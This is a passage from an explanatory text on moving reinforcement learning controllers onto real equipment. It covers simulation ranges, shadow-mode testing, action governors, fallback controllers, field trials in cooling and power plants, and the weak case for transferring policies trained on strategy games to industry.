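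The usual remedy is *domain randomisation*, in which the simulator draws new values for uncertain quantities before each training episode. The ranges should come from measurements. If 50 robots stop from full speed in 1.6 to 2.3 metres, a range of 1.5 to 2.6 leaves some room for wear. The agent isn't given the stopping distance, so it has to keep a gap that suits the worst robot or infer how well each robot brakes from how it responds. A much wider range can make the agent too cautious. If the simulator sometimes draws a stopping distance of four metres, the agent may keep every robot far from its neighbours and deliver too little to be worth installing.

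Drawing each quantity separately makes bad combinations rare. If 5 per cent of episodes have worn brakes, 5 per cent have late position reports and 5 per cent have a crowded grid, all three coincide in only one episode in 8,000. They may coincide more often in a real warehouse, such as in the weeks before Christmas, when the grid is full and there is little time for maintenance. The engineer can schedule episodes with such combinations.

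Su and colleagues point out that slow sensors, an uneven network and computing time can make a command arrive too late to work. A robot moving at three metres a second travels 60 centimetres in 200 milliseconds. They suggest that the agent predict where the system will be when the command arrives, and prepare commands in advance for local storage. This helps when the delay is constant, but if it varies between 100 and 300 milliseconds, a correction for the average can still be wrong by 30 centimetres in either direction.

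The simulator should also lose some commands, because an agent whose commands were always carried out in training may react badly when a robot fails to brake as instructed. If 20 robots are each sent one command per second and one in a thousand is lost, the fleet loses 72 commands an hour. Su and colleagues recommend that equipment acknowledge every command, so that the system can resend lost ones, and that a monitor compare each expected movement with the actual one.

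### Running silently beside the existing controller

On the real plant, the agent can start in *shadow mode*, where it receives live data and records what it would do while the existing controller continues to run the equipment. This lets engineers check whether the sensor data arrive in the expected form, whether the agent responds in time, and how often its choices differ from the controller's.

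Twenty robots that each need one decision per second need about 1.7 million a day. If the agent disagrees with 1 per cent of them, the log will grow by more than 17,000 disagreements a day. Most will be harmless, such as turning left instead of right around an obstacle. A program can sort the disagreements by distance to the nearest robot and replay the most alarming ones in the simulator.

Shadow mode can't show where the agent's decisions lead. Suppose the agent proposes a short cut, but the existing controller sends the robot the long way round. The agent then has to make its next proposal from the long route, so it is never tested in the middle of the short cut, where the danger may be. A month without an alarming proposal is therefore a reason to continue to the next stage, but it sets no upper bound on the agent's collision rate.

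The agent might next drive one of the twenty robots. On a site with a thousand trips a day, that robot makes about 50, so it needs 60 days to complete the 3,000 collision-free trips that would rule out a collision rate above one in a thousand. The count has to start again when the agent takes over more robots, because the first robot drove in traffic that the old controller organised, and a fleet driven by the agent creates different traffic.

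### Hard limits and a fallback

During this stage, the agent should act only through a filter that enforces hard limits. Andersen's dissertation suggests an *action governor* for S-ORACLE. *Safe Control and Learning Using Generalized Action Governor* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a supervisory scheme added to an ordinary control loop. It adjusts actions as they arrive to keep the system's state and inputs within their limits. The theory covers systems with bounded uncertainty.

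The governor searches for the action closest to the agent's request that keeps the next state inside a safe set for every disturbance within the bounds. Take a server room that must stay at or below 27 °C. The room is now at 26.2 °C, and the computers are forecast to add 1 degree over the next step, with an error of up to 0.3 degrees. The agent requests 0.3 degrees of cooling to save electricity. In the worst case, the room would reach 26.2 + 1 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 27.2 °C. The governor therefore raises the cooling to 0.5 degrees, which keeps the worst case at 27 °C.

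A room that starts below the limit can stay there as long as the equipment can cool it faster than it can heat up. Cooling of 2 °C per step is enough to offset the worst heating of 1.3 °C. If a fault halves the cooling to 1 °C, a room at 27 °C may reach 27.3 °C whatever the governor does. The governor has to allow for such faults in advance, for example by keeping the room cool enough to stay below the limit while a spare unit starts.

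Earlier governors generally required a set of safe states that the system never leaves once it enters. Fang and colleagues relax this requirement, which could make the method usable where such a set is hard to find.

A governor would add a hard limit to S-ORACLE, which only discourages risky actions. The governor should not use S-ORACLE's learned dynamics model for its predictions, because it would then allow any action the model wrongly rates as safe. A separate calculation from measured braking distances is not affected by the model's errors.

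The existing controller is the natural fallback, but it can recover the plant only from situations it was designed to handle. Suppose it always keeps robots two metres apart, while the new agent lets them follow at one metre. If the agent's software crashes and the existing controller takes over, the robots may already be too close for its braking rule. Before approving an action, the governor should therefore check whether the existing controller could still avoid a collision if it took over at the next tick. This restricts the agent more than a collision check alone and gives up some of the efficiency that justified the project.

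If the fallback program takes over at a gap of 1 metre and returns control at 1.01 metres, the two programs may alternate several times a second and give the robot contradictory commands. Setting the thresholds further apart, for instance taking over at 1 metre and returning control at 2, prevents this.

The right emergency action also depends on the plant. Warehouse robots can usually stop, although stopping one at a busy junction may cause a pile-up if its neighbours don't stop as well. Data centre cooling and power grids have to keep running while an engineer investigates.

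Some decisions should stay with conventional equipment permanently. Su and colleagues consider safe reinforcement learning unsuitable for protective relays, which must isolate electrical faults within milliseconds, and for dispatching the core of a power grid, where even occasional violations are unacceptable. In a warehouse, the emergency brake plays the same role as a relay. A learned agent can decide which robot fetches which bin, while a fixed rule and a distance sensor control braking over the last half-metre.

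### What field trials have shown

Su and colleagues recommend starting with low-risk pilots, such as cooling a single building, before moving to regional power grids. Most of the deployments they describe follow that order.

DeepMind's controller for cooling Google's data centres is the best-known example of a learned controller on real equipment. Every five minutes it collects readings from thousands of sensors, uses neural networks to predict the effects of different cooling actions, and picks the one that should use the least energy within the safety constraints. The local control system checks the command before carrying it out. This is the same arrangement as an agent whose actions pass through a governor, and the cooling process is slow enough for a person to step in.

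Su and colleagues also report these results:

| Site | How the agent learned | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Two commercial cooling systems, with DeepMind and Google | Reinforcement learning with constraints | Energy savings of about 9% and 13% |
| Small data centres of the Canadian telecoms company TELUS | Reinforcement learning with a dynamics model | Nearly 12% less electricity a year |
| A 15,000 m² commercial building in northern Europe | Practice in a digital twin fitted to energy data | 54% lower spending on heating, ventilation and cooling |
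| Four gas turbines, with the Dubai utility DEWA and Siemens Energy | Reinforcement learning with a digital twin | Potential for lower emissions, and about 25% fewer outages expected after upgrades |
| Four coal-fired power plants in China | One to two years of operating records | Combustion efficiency up by as much as 0.52% |

Su and colleagues do not mention games in the training of any of these systems. The agents learned from plant data, digital twins or the plant itself.

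The coal-plant system, DeepThermal, comes closest to the Agder group's four-step procedure. Its developers trained it entirely on historical records and used a Lagrange multiplier to handle the constraints. The plants have more than 800 sensors and about 100 control variables, which the developers condensed into 100 to 170 inputs and 30 to 50 actions. In trials at three load levels, efficiency rose by up to 0.52, 0.31 and 0.48 per cent within about an hour. This is good evidence that an agent trained only on a working plant's records can improve the plant's efficiency.

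The trial results are much weaker evidence of safety. Each trial lasted between 60 and 90 minutes, so a dangerous event that occurs once a month would almost certainly not have appeared. The other results in the table are also savings or forecasts. Su and colleagues give no counts of violations or fallback interventions for any of the sites. They treat every deployed agent as an example of safe reinforcement learning, reasoning that a method used in practice must avoid violations. Operators may demand this, but that doesn't show whether the agents comply.

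Cooling is also an easier problem than warehouse traffic. A cooling controller that acts every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year, while a fleet of twenty robots, at one decision per robot per second, needs more than that in two hours. Temperatures drift slowly, so there is usually time to correct a poor decision, whereas two robots on a collision course may leave less than a second.

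### The missing transfer from strategy games

Su and colleagues do not describe any policy that was trained in a strategy game and then used to run a plant. The University of Agder states that Andersen tested his techniques in "mission-critical industrial systems" as well as in games. However, the warehouse results in his dissertation come from a simulator, and the industrial trials in the university's paid press release involved detecting faulty products.

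Transferring a trained policy directly to real equipment would make little sense. A network trained to send workers to a gold mine has inputs for units and terrain and outputs for harvesting and attacking, none of which corresponds to a valve or a compressor. A training method can transfer more easily, because an engineer can use it to train a new policy for the new problem.

Methods have moved from games towards industry. DQN became known for playing Atari games, and Marchesini and colleagues tested it on simulated power grids. They also suggest trying AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by combining learning with a search through possible moves.

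The closest link to real-time strategy games is a technique called *factored action spaces*. Su and colleagues recommend it for large power grids and mention its success in StarCraft and in Dota 2, a team battle game. Suppose an agent controls twenty robots with five actions each. If it treats every combination of orders as a separate action, it has 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, to choose from. A factored agent picks one of the five actions for each robot separately, so its network needs only 100 outputs.

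This saving weakens coordination. If the agent makes each choice without regard to the others, it may send two robots into the same empty cell, even though each move is sensible by itself. In StarCraft, units that get in each other's way are briefly delayed. In a warehouse, robots collide, and on a power grid, two operators could overload the same line with switching actions that are each reasonable alone. An engineer who borrows the technique has to add a check on the combined action and test that check separately on the industrial problem.
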